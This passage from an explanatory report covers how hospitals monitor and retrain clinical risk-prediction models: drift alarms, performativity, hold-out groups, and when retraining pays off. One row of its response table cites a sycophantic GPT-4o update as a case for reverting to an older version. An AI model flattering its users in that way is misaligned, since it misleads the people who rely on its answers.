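Over ten years, its alarms led to two updates of the death model, four of the pneumonia model and six of the readmission model. Four of the 12 updates came in 2014, the first year after training, and four in 2020, when the pandemic began. The 2014 updates may reflect imperfect initial calibration as much as drift. Nobody knows when the models began to deteriorate, so the results can't show how many alarms were late or false.

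Monitoring calibration alone also missed other problems. The updates kept the death and pneumonia models calibrated but didn't restore their accuracy. In the readmission model, they restored both calibration and accuracy, but sensitivity fell below its original level, although it had been rising in the model that received no updates. That drop would have mattered to a hospital that relied on the score to find patients at risk.

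### A test for harm beyond a tolerated level

An alarm for any deterioration can be a nuisance if small losses don't matter. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, designed a test that lets the user state how much loss is acceptable. The user chooses a measure of error for each case, such as 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one, and a tolerance, ε. The test compares two quantities:

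- U₀, an upper confidence bound on the model's original error rate, calculated once from labelled baseline cases
- L_t, a lower confidence bound on its average error rate since monitoring began, recalculated as labels arrive

It raises an alarm when

L_t > U₀ + ε

Suppose the model was wrong in 10% of baseline cases and the tolerance is 5 points. With 1,000 baseline cases, the margin for uncertainty in the paper's simulations was about 2.5 points, so U₀ is 12.5%. The alarm goes off only when the evidence shows that the average error rate is above 17.5%. A larger baseline sample would lower that threshold toward 15%.

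The lower bound holds at every moment simultaneously, so staff can check it after each patient. If the average error rate never exceeds the tolerated level, the chance of ever getting a false alarm stays below a chosen limit, such as 5%. A CUSUM chart, by contrast, will produce a false alarm if it runs long enough. Podkopaev and Ramdas also showed that an ordinary confidence bound, designed for a single check, soon exceeded its 10% error limit when they recalculated it continuously.

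The guarantee requires that errors have a fixed maximum and that cases are independent of one another, but it assumes nothing about how the data drift. Hourly scores for the same patient are not independent, so a hospital would need to use one case per patient or adapt the method. The labelled cases must also represent the patients the hospital wants to monitor.

The published experiments used images rather than patients. In one, a network read distorted handwritten digits, and the test was set to detect a 10-point rise in errors. Only shifting the digits within the image consistently triggered an alarm, although this distortion looked the mildest to a person. In another, researchers added fog to photographs, and only the heaviest fog consistently triggered an alarm. The test ignored visible changes that did little harm, as its designers intended.

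Because the test averages errors over all cases since the start, it detects late failures slowly. If a model has an error rate of 10% for 1,000 cases and then 25%, the average doesn't pass 15% until 500 more cases have arrived. If the rate rises after 10,000 cases instead, it takes 5,000 more. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at each time point and raising an alarm when any of them does. This guarantees only that false alarms will be at least 1/δ time points apart on average, where δ is each test's false-alarm limit. At δ = 0.01 with weekly data, that is 100 weeks. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) develops this kind of change detection further, with a detection delay that shrinks as the harm grows.

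The supply of labels also limits performance tracking. The 2026 method by Zhang and colleagues, which uses a few true labels to correct a second model's estimates, extends the same test. The researchers gave the method one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases per step.

| Task | Error passes the tolerated level | Alarm, labels only | Alarm, with unlabelled cases added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images with increasing noise | Step 600 | Step 800 | Step 760 |
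| Language model answering harder questions | Step 280 | Step 530 | Step 500 |

The extra data shortened the delay by 20% in the first task and 12% in the second. A version with no true labels raised no alarm in the image task. A better second model moved the average alarm in the question-answering task from step 509 to step 450. These gains are useful, but both methods still needed hundreds of labelled cases in total, even with an overall false-alarm limit of 25%, which is looser than most hospitals would accept.

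### Small hospitals, rare outcomes and late labels

The CUSUM chart with a limit of 8 took five weeks, or about 500 patients, to detect a rise in risk from 10% to 14%. A hospital with ten such patients a week would wait almost a year. It could cut the delay to about 30 weeks by choosing a limit of 4 and updating the chart after every 100 patients. False alarms would still be more than five years apart, because the time between them also depends on the number of patients.

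Changes in rare outcomes also take a long time to detect. For an outcome with a risk of 1%, detecting a rise to 1.4% takes about 5,000 patients. Detection is even slower in subgroups. If women make up 9% of patients, a separate chart for women takes about 11 times as long to detect a change as the chart for everyone. Each additional chart also adds false alarms.

*Open questions and research gaps* suggests that small hospitals could monitor models together, perhaps through the regional networks that already exchange their records. Pooling works well for detecting a change that affects every member, such as a new treatment, but it is poor at finding a local fault. If the event rate rises by 40% at one of ten equal hospitals, the pooled rate rises by only 4%.

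Late labels introduce a bias as well as a delay. The hospital knows about a readmission on the day it happens, but can count a patient as not readmitted only after day 30. A chart that used each label as soon as it arrived would at first contain only readmissions. To avoid this, the hospital should group patients by discharge date and wait until the whole group has completed 30 days. Because of this wait, a change that takes five weeks of discharges to detect is found more than nine weeks after it begins.

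Some outcomes never reach the hospital's records. Vanderbilt's data could miss patients who were readmitted to a different hospital, which would make its readmission score appear to overpredict. If the share of missing readmissions stays constant, a baseline from a silent trial will include the same error, and the chart can still detect change. But if another hospital opens nearby, more readmissions will go unrecorded, and the chart may raise an alarm even though the model is working as well as before.

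## What can monitoring show when the model changes the outcomes it predicts?

A chart of observed against expected outcomes can also raise an alarm because the model is helping. If doctors treat the patients a model flags, and the treatment works, fewer of them have the outcome than the model predicted. This effect is called performativity, and it makes a successful model hard to distinguish from one that has drifted.

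### A correct prediction that looks wrong

Suppose a model correctly predicts a 40% risk of a complication for each of 100 patients under usual care, so about 40 would have it. Alerts fire at 30%, so doctors give all 100 an extra treatment that halves the risk. Only 20 have the complication, and the model now seems to overstate the risk twofold. If the hospital recalibrates the model on these records, the next 100 similar patients get a score of 20%. No alert fires, nobody gets the extra treatment, and the risk returns to 40%.

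| Model version | Predicted risk | Alert fires? | Patients with the complication | Apparent fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40% | Yes | 20 | Overstates risk |
| Recalibrated once | 20% | No | 40 | Understates risk |
| Recalibrated twice | 40% | Yes | 20 | Overstates risk |

The trouble comes from confusing two risks. A doctor deciding whether to add a treatment needs to know the patient's risk under usual care without the score. The hospital's records after launch instead reflect the risk once doctors have seen the score and acted on it.

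Repeated updating sometimes settles on a stable score instead of swinging back and forth, but the stable result can also be bad. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) describes a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it. If doctors treat in proportion to the score, the score might settle at 30%. Doctors then treat less intensively than a 50% risk would justify, which leaves the patient's actual risk at 30%. The score is perfectly calibrated even though the patient is undertreated.

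### Retraining in simulated intensive care

In 2023 Akhil Vaid and colleagues simulated the problem using 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston (results reported in ACP Internist, *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time*, 2023).

| Scenario | Result |
|---|---|
| A hospital uses a model that predicts death, then retrains it once | The model loses 9% to 39% of its specificity |
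| A hospital uses a model that predicts kidney injury, then trains a new one to predict death | The new model loses 8% to 15% of its specificity |
| A hospital uses both models at once | Each lowers the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

If these are relative losses and specificity starts at 80%, the worst case in the first row lowers it to 49%. About half the patients who were going to survive would then trigger an alert.

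The second scenario is easy to overlook because the new model has never influenced anyone's care. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* uses sepsis, which can be fatal, as an example. A model that helps doctors prevent sepsis also prevents some deaths, so later records no longer show how dangerous the early signs were.

The size of any loss depends on how often doctors follow the model and how well the treatment works, and researchers have to assume values for both in a simulation. The study is therefore good evidence that retraining can backfire, but it doesn't reliably show how large the loss would be at a particular hospital. Vaid and colleagues recommend simulating the updating plan at each site before using a model there. They also want hospitals to record which patients' care a prediction has influenced, since most of the proposed remedies need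 that information.

### Scotland's emergency-admission score

Scotland's health service has faced this problem on a national scale. Its SPARRA score estimates a person's risk of an emergency hospital admission in the next 12 months. Public Health Scotland calculates it monthly for almost the whole population, and family doctors can use it to plan extra care. Version 3 came into use in 2012–13, and its formula stayed fixed for a decade.

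*Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (Liley, Bohner and colleagues, 2024) describes version 4 of the tool, trained on the records of about 4.8 million people from 2013 to 2018. Doctors could see version 3's scores throughout those years. If version 3 gave patients with some condition a high score, and closer follow-up then kept them out of hospital, the condition would look harmless in the new training data. Version 4 would give such patients a low score, and they might lose the follow-up that had kept them well.

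Version 4 had an AUROC of 0.799, compared with 0.781 for version 3. Its 50,000 highest-risk people included about 4,000 more who went on to have an emergency admission or die than version 3's did. Where the two scores differed by more than 10 percentage points, version 4 was better calibrated. But the same would happen if version 3 had been working. In the 100-patient example, a score of 20% fits the records better than the correct score of 40%. Version 4 uses richer data and more flexible methods, so much of its advantage may be real, but how much can't be determined from the records. Liley and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't observe Scottish care without version 3, because it was so widely available.

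They propose showing doctors whichever of the two scores is higher, which slightly worsens AUROC and calibration. In the 100-patient example, doctors would see 40% instead of 20% and would keep treating. The rule's weakness is that it can only raise a score. If a new drug made some condition less dangerous for everyone, doctors would still see version 3's old estimate, and adding a fifth and sixth version under the same rule would make the overstatement worse.

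### When a rising AUROC means harm

A model can also harm patients while appearing accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes such a case. In its example, a hospital gives palliative radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate, then reserves radiotherapy for patients with slow-growing tumours, who tend to live longer. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients it was helping, and their early deaths seem to confirm the model's prediction.

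The table gives invented numbers for this case and for the opposite case, in which a hospital starts giving a preventive drug to high-risk patients. Each hospital has 100 patients, 50 in each risk group.

| | Radiotherapy, before → after | Preventive drug, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the treatment | Everyone → low-risk half | No one → high-risk half |
| Bad outcomes, high-risk half | 25 → 35 | 20 → 10 |
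| Bad outcomes, low-risk half | 15 → 15 | 5 → 5 |
| AUROC | 0.60 → 0.70 | 0.70 → 0.60 |

The radiotherapy model causes ten extra deaths, but its AUROC rises because outcomes in the two groups now differ more, which makes the groups easier to rank. The drug model prevents ten bad outcomes, but its AUROC falls because outcomes in the two groups have become more similar. A hospital that judged the models by AUROC would keep the harmful radiotherapy model and might withdraw the drug model.

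The formal result covers a simple setting with one treatment, either given or withheld, and one yes-or-no feature that divides patients into two groups. Before the model was deployed, either everyone got the treatment or nobody did. Afterwards, one group gets it and the other doesn't, while the mix of patients stays the same. Because only one group's care changes, the change in AUROC shows whether that group's outcomes improved or worsened.

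| Who gets the treatment now | Who got it before | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk patients | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Low-risk patients | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| High-risk patients | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| High-risk patients | No one | Harm | Benefit |

"Harm" here refers only to the predicted outcome, so it doesn't count the side effects that the radiotherapy patients avoided. In the paper's numerical experiments, harmful models arose with ordinary treatment effects, and some gained more than 0.1 in AUROC. A model's accuracy on past records made no difference to whether it caused harm.

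Few hospitals meet these conditions, since doctors usually treat some patients and not others before a model is deployed. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest using the table to look for past harm from models that weren't properly tested, but advise against relying on it for new models.

They also prove that if a model was calibrated on past records and is still calibrated once doctors use it, then it either changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where the treatment has no effect. In their setting, perfect calibration after launch is therefore a sign that the model is useless for treatment decisions. The proof assumes that nothing else changes. If the untreated risk of the 100 patients had drifted from 40% to 80%, treatment would have brought their risk back to 40%, and a very useful model would have looked perfectly calibrated.

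### Monitoring only the patients who received standard care

One way around the problem is to check the model only on patients who received standard care, with no extra treatment. The model hasn't altered their outcomes, but they aren't typical of all patients. If doctors treat most high-risk patients, those left are mainly low-risk, and the model's AUROC on them can change whenever doctors start to trust the model more or less. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, recommend monitoring calibration instead, because it compares patients with the same score. They prove that this works under either of two conditions.

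The first condition is conditional exchangeability. Among patients with the same score, those who are treated and those who aren't must have the same average risk under standard care. Suppose 200 patients have a score of 40% and doctors treat half of them. If the condition holds and the model is right, about 40 of the 100 untreated patients will have the outcome. The condition fails if doctors also act on something the score doesn't account for, such as how ill a patient looks. They might then treat the sicker half, leaving 100 untreated patients with an average risk of 30%, and the model would seem to overpredict by 10 percentage points. If the record includes that information, the analyst can compare patients who match on it as well as on the score.

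The second condition, time-constant selection bias, allows such a gap as long as its size doesn't change. If the risk for everyone with that score rises from 40% to 48%, the rate among untreated patients rises from 30% to 38%. The untreated rate understates the risk by 10 points but still shows the 8-point rise, which is enough for a drift alarm. The monitor has to measure the change in percentage points, because a gap that stays constant in percentage points doesn't stay constant in odds.

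Their chart extends the ordinary CUSUM, which adds up differences between observed and expected events. They call it "score-based" after a statistical quantity unrelated to risk scores.

1. The software fits a calibration curve to an initial batch of untreated patients, so the model doesn't have to be well calibrated at the start.
2. For each later untreated patient it calculates (y − p) × z. Here y is 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if it didn't, p is the risk according to the curve, and z contains the number 1 and the model's prediction. The first part responds to a general rise or fall in risk, and the second to a change that grows with the score. To measure changes in percentage points, the software also divides by p(1 − p).
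3. It adds up these values from every possible starting date to the present and keeps the largest total, whether positive or negative.
4. It sets the alarm limit by simulation and updates it after every patient, much as Franck and colleagues' chart does, so it can cope when doctors begin to treat more people or different ones.

In simulations, doctors' heavy trust in the model sometimes made drift harder to detect. When doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%, and the drift mainly affected high-risk patients, detection took much longer because few of those patients were left to monitor. When risks changed as much among low-risk patients as among high-risk ones, trust made little difference. In the worst case tested for changing selection bias, doctors began relying more on unrecorded information just as the drift began, and the chance of an alarm fell by 30%.

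The researchers also ran the chart on past surgical records from the University of California, San Francisco, using a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after an operation. They counted patients who received two or more anti-nausea drugs as treated. The chart began to climb in May 2020, early in the pandemic, and raised an alarm late that year. When they retrained the model after every 10 patients, using 40% of patients for retraining and the other 60% for monitoring, the chart raised no alarm. The retrained model's AUROC was still only 0.63. Because the model had never influenced anyone's care, this test showed that the chart can detect drift in real records, but not that it can separate drift from performativity.

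### Choosing data with a causal diagram

*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) presents a causal diagram for a model that predicts readmission within 30 days. Each arrow in the diagram runs from a factor to something it affects. Doctors see the predicted risk and decide whether to book a follow-up appointment five days after discharge. Arrows run to that decision from the patient's characteristics, the model's prediction and outside factors such as how well the model has done lately, and another arrow runs from the decision to readmission.

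The bias comes from the factors that influence the decision to follow up. A hospital can address it by assigning follow-up at random, with known probabilities, or by letting doctors choose and adjusting for their recorded reasons. The usual adjustment gives more weight to patients whose treatment was unusual for their type. If a certain type of patient has an 80% chance of follow-up, each one who doesn't get it counts as five patients. This adjustment fails if doctors follow the model so closely that every patient of that type gets follow-up, which becomes more likely as the model becomes more accurate.

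The right choice also depends on what the hospital wants to detect. The negative predictive value (NPV) in the table is the share of patients without an alert who don't have the outcome.

| What the monitor checks | Needed with randomised follow-up | Needed when doctors choose |
|---|---|---|
| Average PPV and NPV | Some chance of each option for every type of patient | The same, plus records of all the reasons for follow-up and a preliminary study of doctors' choices |
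| PPV and NPV in chosen subgroups | As above | As above |
| Whether predicted risks are too extreme in any subgroup | No further assumptions | Records of all the reasons for follow-up |

The third check doesn't require weights because this model predicts two risks for each patient, one with follow-up and one without. The monitor can compare the patient's outcome with the prediction for the option the patient actually had.

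In simulations, a chart that ignored the doctors' decisions was erratic, sometimes the fastest to detect a change and sometimes among the slowest. Of the checks that accounted for those decisions, the third was consistently the most powerful. Randomising follow-up sped up detection when the change affected patients who received it, because more patients then did, but slowed detection when the change affected those who didn't. The third check performed similarly on randomised and ordinary data. Feng and colleagues therefore consider it reasonable to run that check on doctors' ordinary decisions, provided the model starts out well calibrated in every subgroup. Its result is harder to interpret than a fall in PPV, and an alarm may come from a very small subgroup.

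They list other possible sources of bias, and drawing these as arrows would show what randomisation can't fix. For example, emergency staff who see a high score might be more willing to readmit the patient. The score would then affect readmission directly, even if follow-up appointments were assigned at random.

### Three ways to recover the missing comparison

A hold-out group is a set of patients, ideally chosen at random, whose doctors don't see the score. These patients can still have any treatment their doctors would offer without it. If 100 of them have a hidden score of 40% and 40 have the complication, compared with 20 of 100 similar patients whose doctors see the score, then the model is accurate and using it halves the risk. The hospital can also retrain the model on data from the hold-out group, so that it doesn't learn the effects of its own alerts.

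Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that patients who had a visible score but no treatment can't replace this group. Their argument is compatible with the method for monitoring standard-care patients, because a constant bias cancels out when a chart is used to detect change. A model retrained on those patients, however, would learn the bias.

The best size for the group is a compromise. If n of N patients are in it, the total cost is

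k₁ × n + k₂(n) × (N − n)

where k₁ is the cost of going without a score and k₂(n) is the cost per patient of using a model trained on n people, which falls as n grows. In an invented example with 100,000 patients, going without the score causes 2 extra complications per 100 people, and a model trained on n people causes 10 ÷ n extra per person.

| Size of hold-out group | Extra complications |
|---|---|
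| 1,000 | 1,010 |
| 7,000 | 273 |
| 30,000 | 623 |

The total is lowest with about 7,000 people held out, or 7% of the population. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that with well-chosen group sizes and update intervals, the total can grow as N^(2/3), where N is the population size. It grows at least in proportion to N if the model is never updated or is retrained on everyone. For a population eight times as large, the total would be about four times as large with hold-out groups, instead of at least eight. The proof assumes steady drift and a benefit that depends directly on the score's accuracy, so it supports hold-out groups mainly for large populations and scores that help.

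The second remedy is to record treatments and adjust for them statistically, so the score can still be used for every patient. But a surgeon may not know how much a risk score influenced a decision to operate, and the medical record almost certainly won't include this information. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, add that most British healthcare settings lack the digital systems to record such interventions.

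Randomised switching, the third remedy, turns the score on and off by ward, clinician or week and compares all patients' outcomes. It is the most direct test of whether using the model helps. Van Amsterdam and colleagues favour a version that randomly gives only some clinicians access to the model. However, *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* warns that a model may be out of date by the end of a trial lasting a year or more.

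Small effects also need many patients. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose assigning predictions at random before a model is even built, to find out whether predictions affect outcomes at all. If the outcome rates in the two groups are a and b, their estimate of the minimum size of each group is

3.84 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] ÷ [2(a − b)²]

For rates of 40% and 20%, this gives about 40 patients per group. Detecting a half-point change in a rare outcome, as in the Kenyan clinics example, takes thousands. At the minimum size, an average result only just reaches statistical significance, so the test would miss the effect about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it takes roughly twice as many patients. Switching by ward takes even more, because patients on the same ward tend to be alike. Giving doctors made-up predictions would be hard to defend in a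 hospital, but the same calculation applies to showing or hiding a real score.

### The objection to withholding a score

If a score helps doctors, hiding it from some of them puts their patients at a disadvantage for other people's benefit. Chislett and colleagues accept that this can breach a doctor's duty to act in the individual patient's interest. Under random selection, the patient may also never have agreed to take part.

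Their main reply is that the alternatives also cause harm. Without a hold-out group, the score gradually becomes less accurate for everyone, and it may understate risk for the patients most at risk. Held-out patients go without the score but can still get every treatment. The reply is strongest where going without the score matters little. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues give the example of tooth decay, which isn't life-threatening and which dentists usually find without a score. They concede that if leaving even one patient without a score is unacceptable, a hospital has to accept a less accurate one. Chislett and colleagues add that where missing an intervention could cause serious harm, even a volunteer's consent may not justify withholding the score.

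Asking patients to volunteer for the held-out group respects their choices, but volunteers differ from other patients, and a model retrained on them may do worse for everyone else. Selecting whole hospitals or districts at random gives patients in the same place the same care, but care then depends on where a patient lives. It also stops doctors from learning how the score tends to rate some patients and applying that to the held-out ones.

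The objection to randomly withholding a score assumes that the score helps patients, which few of the studies behind such scores have tested. If nobody knows whether using a score improves outcomes, a patient without it may be no worse off, and withholding it at random is close to running an ordinary trial. Withholding is harder to justify when the score has a proven benefit. For retraining, the hospital can limit the loss to patients by withholding the score only for a short period before each update, but measuring the benefit continuously would mean always withholding it from some patients.

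## When should an alarm lead to retraining?

Retraining is only one possible response to an alarm, and it can do harm if it doesn't address the cause. For instance, if a laboratory starts reporting a result in a different unit, a model retrained on recent records learns from a mixture of the two units. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues argue in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* that detecting a shift isn't enough, because the right remedy depends on the type of shift.

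### Six possible responses

The table runs from the least drastic response to the most drastic.

| Response | Cause it suits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the data feed | Inputs arrive wrong, missing or under a new code | Boston's new code for heart rate |
| Change the alert threshold | The ranking holds, but too many or too few patients trigger an alert | Newer mammography scanners in London |
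| Recalibrate | The ranking holds, but the risks are too high or too low | Falling rates of kidney injury in VA hospitals |
| Refit | Inputs now relate differently to the outcome | More sensitive troponin tests |
| Return to an older version | The trouble began with an update | The sycophantic GPT-4o update |
| Withdraw | No available version is safe or useful | Sepsis alerts that nurses couldn't keep up with |

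In *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor*, Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues (2022) describe typical faults in a data feed, such as a value that switches from kilograms to grams. In another example, an upstream program changes how it encodes a category, and an alarm reports that the number of input columns is wrong. They suggest that rolling back the deployment may be the quickest fix.

A new threshold changes who triggers an alert but leaves the scores alone. Recalibration changes the scores but keeps patients in the same order. The usual method estimates two numbers, a and b, from recent outcomes:

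new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

With b = 1 and a = −0.69, every patient's odds halve, so a risk of 10% becomes about 5%. A value of b between 0 and 1 makes extreme predictions more moderate. Recalibration estimates only two numbers, so it needs far fewer recent outcomes than refitting the whole model. It can't raise an AUROC that has fallen, and it is the wrong remedy if risks fell only because doctors treated the patients the model had flagged.

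A hospital doesn't have to try these responses in order. If patients may be at risk, it can pause the model first and look for the cause afterwards. If the model was helping, a pause takes that help away, so staff need a fallback they still know how to use.

### Four kinds of trigger

A retraining trigger is a rule, fixed in advance, that says when to update a model.

| Trigger | What it needs | Main weakness |
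|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | A calendar | Ignores whether anything has changed |
| Detected input shift | Recent inputs or model outputs | Reacts to harmless shifts and can miss concept shift |
| Measured loss of performance | Recent outcomes | Reacts late, and can mistake harder cases for an outdated model |
| Expected cost | Past performance and an estimate of costs | Depends on a forecast |

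An input-shift alarm can go off before outcomes are known, but retraining the model requires outcomes. If the shift began last week and the model predicts 30-day readmission, the hospital has no complete records from the new conditions to train on.

Even real drift may not justify retraining. In *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, Mahadevan and Mathioudakis (2023) imagine a firm that predicts house prices for customers who ask only about mansions. If the price of studio apartments changes, retraining would barely improve the answers those customers get. In another example, customers start asking about cases the model has always predicted poorly. Errors rise, but a model trained on new data would make the same errors.

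A hospital can check whether its model is out of date by training a candidate model and comparing the two on the same recent patients. If the candidate is no better, the current model probably isn't out of date, and the hospital should look for better inputs or limit the model's use.

### Fixed schedules in two emergency departments

In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested fixed retraining schedules on 589,310 visits to a medium-sized hospital in Perth, Australia. Their model used information recorded at triage to predict which patients the hospital would admit. They trained it on visits from 2016 and 2017, then replayed the visits from the next six years, either leaving the model unchanged or retraining it on all the data up to that point.

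| Retraining | AUROC | Brier score | Bed error per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.875 | 0.119 | 7.4 |
| Half-yearly | 0.893 | 0.105 | 4.0 |
| Quarterly | 0.892 | 0.105 | 4.5 |

Retraining nearly halved the bed error, the gap between the predicted and actual number of admissions, but improved the AUROC by less than 0.02. The results of quarterly and half-yearly retraining did not differ significantly.

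An input-shift trigger would have been little help here. The population stability index for patients' presenting complaints was above 0.25, the usual cut-off for a substantial change, in 23 of the 24 quarters. Yet in 2018 the unchanged model did about as well as the retrained ones.

The second study, *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (2026), comes from the same research group and used 409,307 visits to Perth Children's Hospital. It compared nine retraining schedules with never retraining, over five simulated years. The table shows six of these ten options.

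| Retraining | AUROC | Bed error per day |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 0.843 | 2.6 |
| Monthly | 0.844 | 2.7 |
| Every three months | 0.842 | 3.7 |
| Yearly | 0.837 | 4.1 |
| Every three years | 0.843 | 5.9 |
| None | 0.822 | 7.7 |

The Brier score was 0.113 with weekly retraining and 0.123 with none. Monthly retraining was not significantly worse than weekly, but retraining every two months or less often led to significantly larger bed errors. A model retrained every three years had the same AUROC as one retrained weekly but more than twice the bed error, so a trigger based on AUROC would not have caught the larger error.

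The bed errors are probably lower than those bed managers would see on a single day. The hospital had about 187 visits a day. With a Brier score of 0.113, even a perfectly calibrated model should miss by about 3.7 beds on an average day through chance alone, if admissions are independent. Overestimates and underestimates probably cancelled out within each week, but the comparison between schedules still holds.

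Monthly retraining uses about a quarter as much computing as weekly retraining, but the saving is small. One retraining took about five minutes on four high-end processors, so a year of weekly updates would take under five hours. Checking 52 new versions a year would cost a hospital far more than the computing. Williams and colleagues suggest retraining when the bed error crosses a set limit, perhaps with a monthly update as a minimum.

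These results probably don't transfer to most clinical risk scores. A hospital knows within hours whether it has admitted a patient, so each update can use very recent outcomes. The models also forecast total demand for beds, so they influence individual patients' outcomes less than a score that prompts treatment does.

### A shift detector in seven Toronto hospitals

*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) tested an input-shift trigger on the records of 143,049 patients who stayed on general medical wards in seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and August 2020. Each day a neural network used 91 inputs, including laboratory tests and imaging reports, to predict whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. The detector applied the maximum mean discrepancy test to the network's outputs, so it didn't need data on who had died.

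In February 2015, two of the hospitals switched to high-sensitivity troponin tests, and the detector found no shift. The new test may have made little difference to this model, or it may have caused concept shift, which a detector based on the model's outputs can miss.

The detector did find shifts at another hospital in 2015 and 2018, when the number of tests for BNP (a marker of heart strain) and D-dimer (a marker of clotting) changed. The model's AUROC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease. It fell by 0.26 for those with nervous system diseases after the BNP change, and by 0.16 for those with digestive diseases after the D-dimer change. A change in how often doctors order a test can therefore affect a model more than a change in the test itself.

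The researchers then replayed the data from March 2019 to August 2020. Each day they compared the latest 14 days with earlier data and updated the model if the detector found a shift. This worked better than updating at fixed intervals of 7 to 60 days. The best settings were a p-value below 0.01, a test on 1,000 encounters and data from the previous 60 days. At that threshold, a daily test would still flag three or four days a year by chance.

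It is unclear what the 60 days refer to. The paper links them to delays in obtaining outcomes, and also mentions an interval of 120 days. An earlier version of the study, *Diagnosing and remediating harmful data shifts* (2023), separates the amount of data used for an update from the time allowed for late outcomes. It found that allowing up to 60 days did little harm. A hospital copying the settings should test the amount of data and the time allowed separately.

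Subasri and colleagues report that during the pandemic, updating the model raised its AUROC by 0.44 compared with leaving it unchanged. That gain is hard to believe because an AUROC can't exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have scored at most 0.56. If the updated model matched the best result for any diagnostic group, 0.87, the unchanged one would have scored 0.43, which is worse than chance. A gain of 0.044 would fit the rest of the paper much better, so the decimal point may be misplaced, but that is only a guess. The study offers some evidence that updating helped, but it doesn't give a usable estimate of how much.

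The study was also a simulation on past records, and the researchers appear to have chosen the trigger's settings using the same 18 months of data on which they measured its benefit. If so, the trigger would look better in the study than in a new hospital or a later year.

### An entropy trigger and heart rhythms

*Entropy-Triggered Retraining as Nonequilibrium Entropy Production in Deployed Machine Learning Systems* (Shikhman, 2026) tests another trigger that uses only the inputs. The trigger estimates the relative entropy between recent inputs and a reference set, which is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they separate. It retrains the model when this value rises more than two standard deviations above its recent average.

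The table compares retraining only when the trigger fires with retraining at every step. Log loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to what happened, so lower is better. A model that always answers 50% scores 0.693.

| Data | Log loss, retraining every step | Log loss, entropy trigger | Retrainings, as a share of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data | 0.559 | 0.561 | 15% |
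| US share prices | 0.698 | 0.702 | 2.0% |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.646 | 0.638 | 2.7% |
| Heart rhythms | 0.129 | 0.322 | 1.5% |

On the heart-rhythm data, the model's typical probability for the correct answer fell from about 88% to 72%. Shikhman attributes this to changes in how the inputs related to abnormal beats. Differences between patients also made the inputs so variable that the relevant changes were hard to detect.

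The good results elsewhere are less impressive because both share-price models did slightly worse than always answering 50%, so the trigger had no useful performance to preserve. The rule may also miss slow drift, since the recent average rises along with the measure.

### Weighing the cost of retraining

None of these triggers takes into account whether an update is worth the resources it uses. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis make this comparison by expressing those resources as a number of wrong predictions. If a five-second retraining counts as much as 150 wrong predictions, it is worthwhile only if it prevents more than 150.

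Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, extended this idea by forecasting future errors. Their total cost, measured in units of the cost of getting every prediction in one period wrong, is

total cost = α × number of retrainings + sum of the error rates in all periods

where

α = cost of one retraining ÷ (cost of one error × predictions per period)

A hypothetical hospital makes 2,000 predictions a month. Each error costs $50 in staff time, and retraining costs $20,000, mostly for checking the new version. α is therefore 20,000 ÷ (50 × 2,000), or 0.2, and each percentage point of error rate costs $1,000 a month.

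| Month | Forecast error, old model | Forecast error, retrained now | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 10% | $2,000 |
| 2 | 13% | 10% | $3,000 |
| 3 | 14% | 11% | $3,000 |
| 4 | 15% | 11% | $4,000 |
| 5 | 16% | 12% | $4,000 |
| 6 | 17% | 12% | $5,000 |
| Total | | | $21,000 |

Retraining barely pays for itself over six months. If the hospital plans to replace the model after three months, it would save only $8,000, less than retraining costs, so it should keep the old version.

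To produce such forecasts, the method records how well earlier versions of the model did in each later period, then fits a simple regression that predicts error from the training date, the date of use, the time between them and the size of the latest input shift. In the experiments it had only 21 past results to start from, so the forecasts were uncertain. The method therefore uses a pessimistic estimate, the 95th percentile of total cost, and retrains only if that estimate is lower with retraining than without it.

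Regol and colleagues tested it over eight periods on seven datasets, none of them clinical. On six of the datasets, it had the lowest cost of the methods compared. On the seventh, which concerned flight delays, its cost was slightly higher than that of Mahadevan and Mathioudakis's method. The next table shows results for predicting electricity prices. The table's best possible schedule is chosen with full knowledge of future errors.

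| Method | Retrainings, α = 0.9 | Total cost, α = 0.9 | Retrainings, α = 0.1 | Total cost, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast and cost | 0.1 | 2.69 | 2.5 | 2.24 |
| Adwin shift detector | 1.0 | 3.27 | 1.0 | 2.47 |
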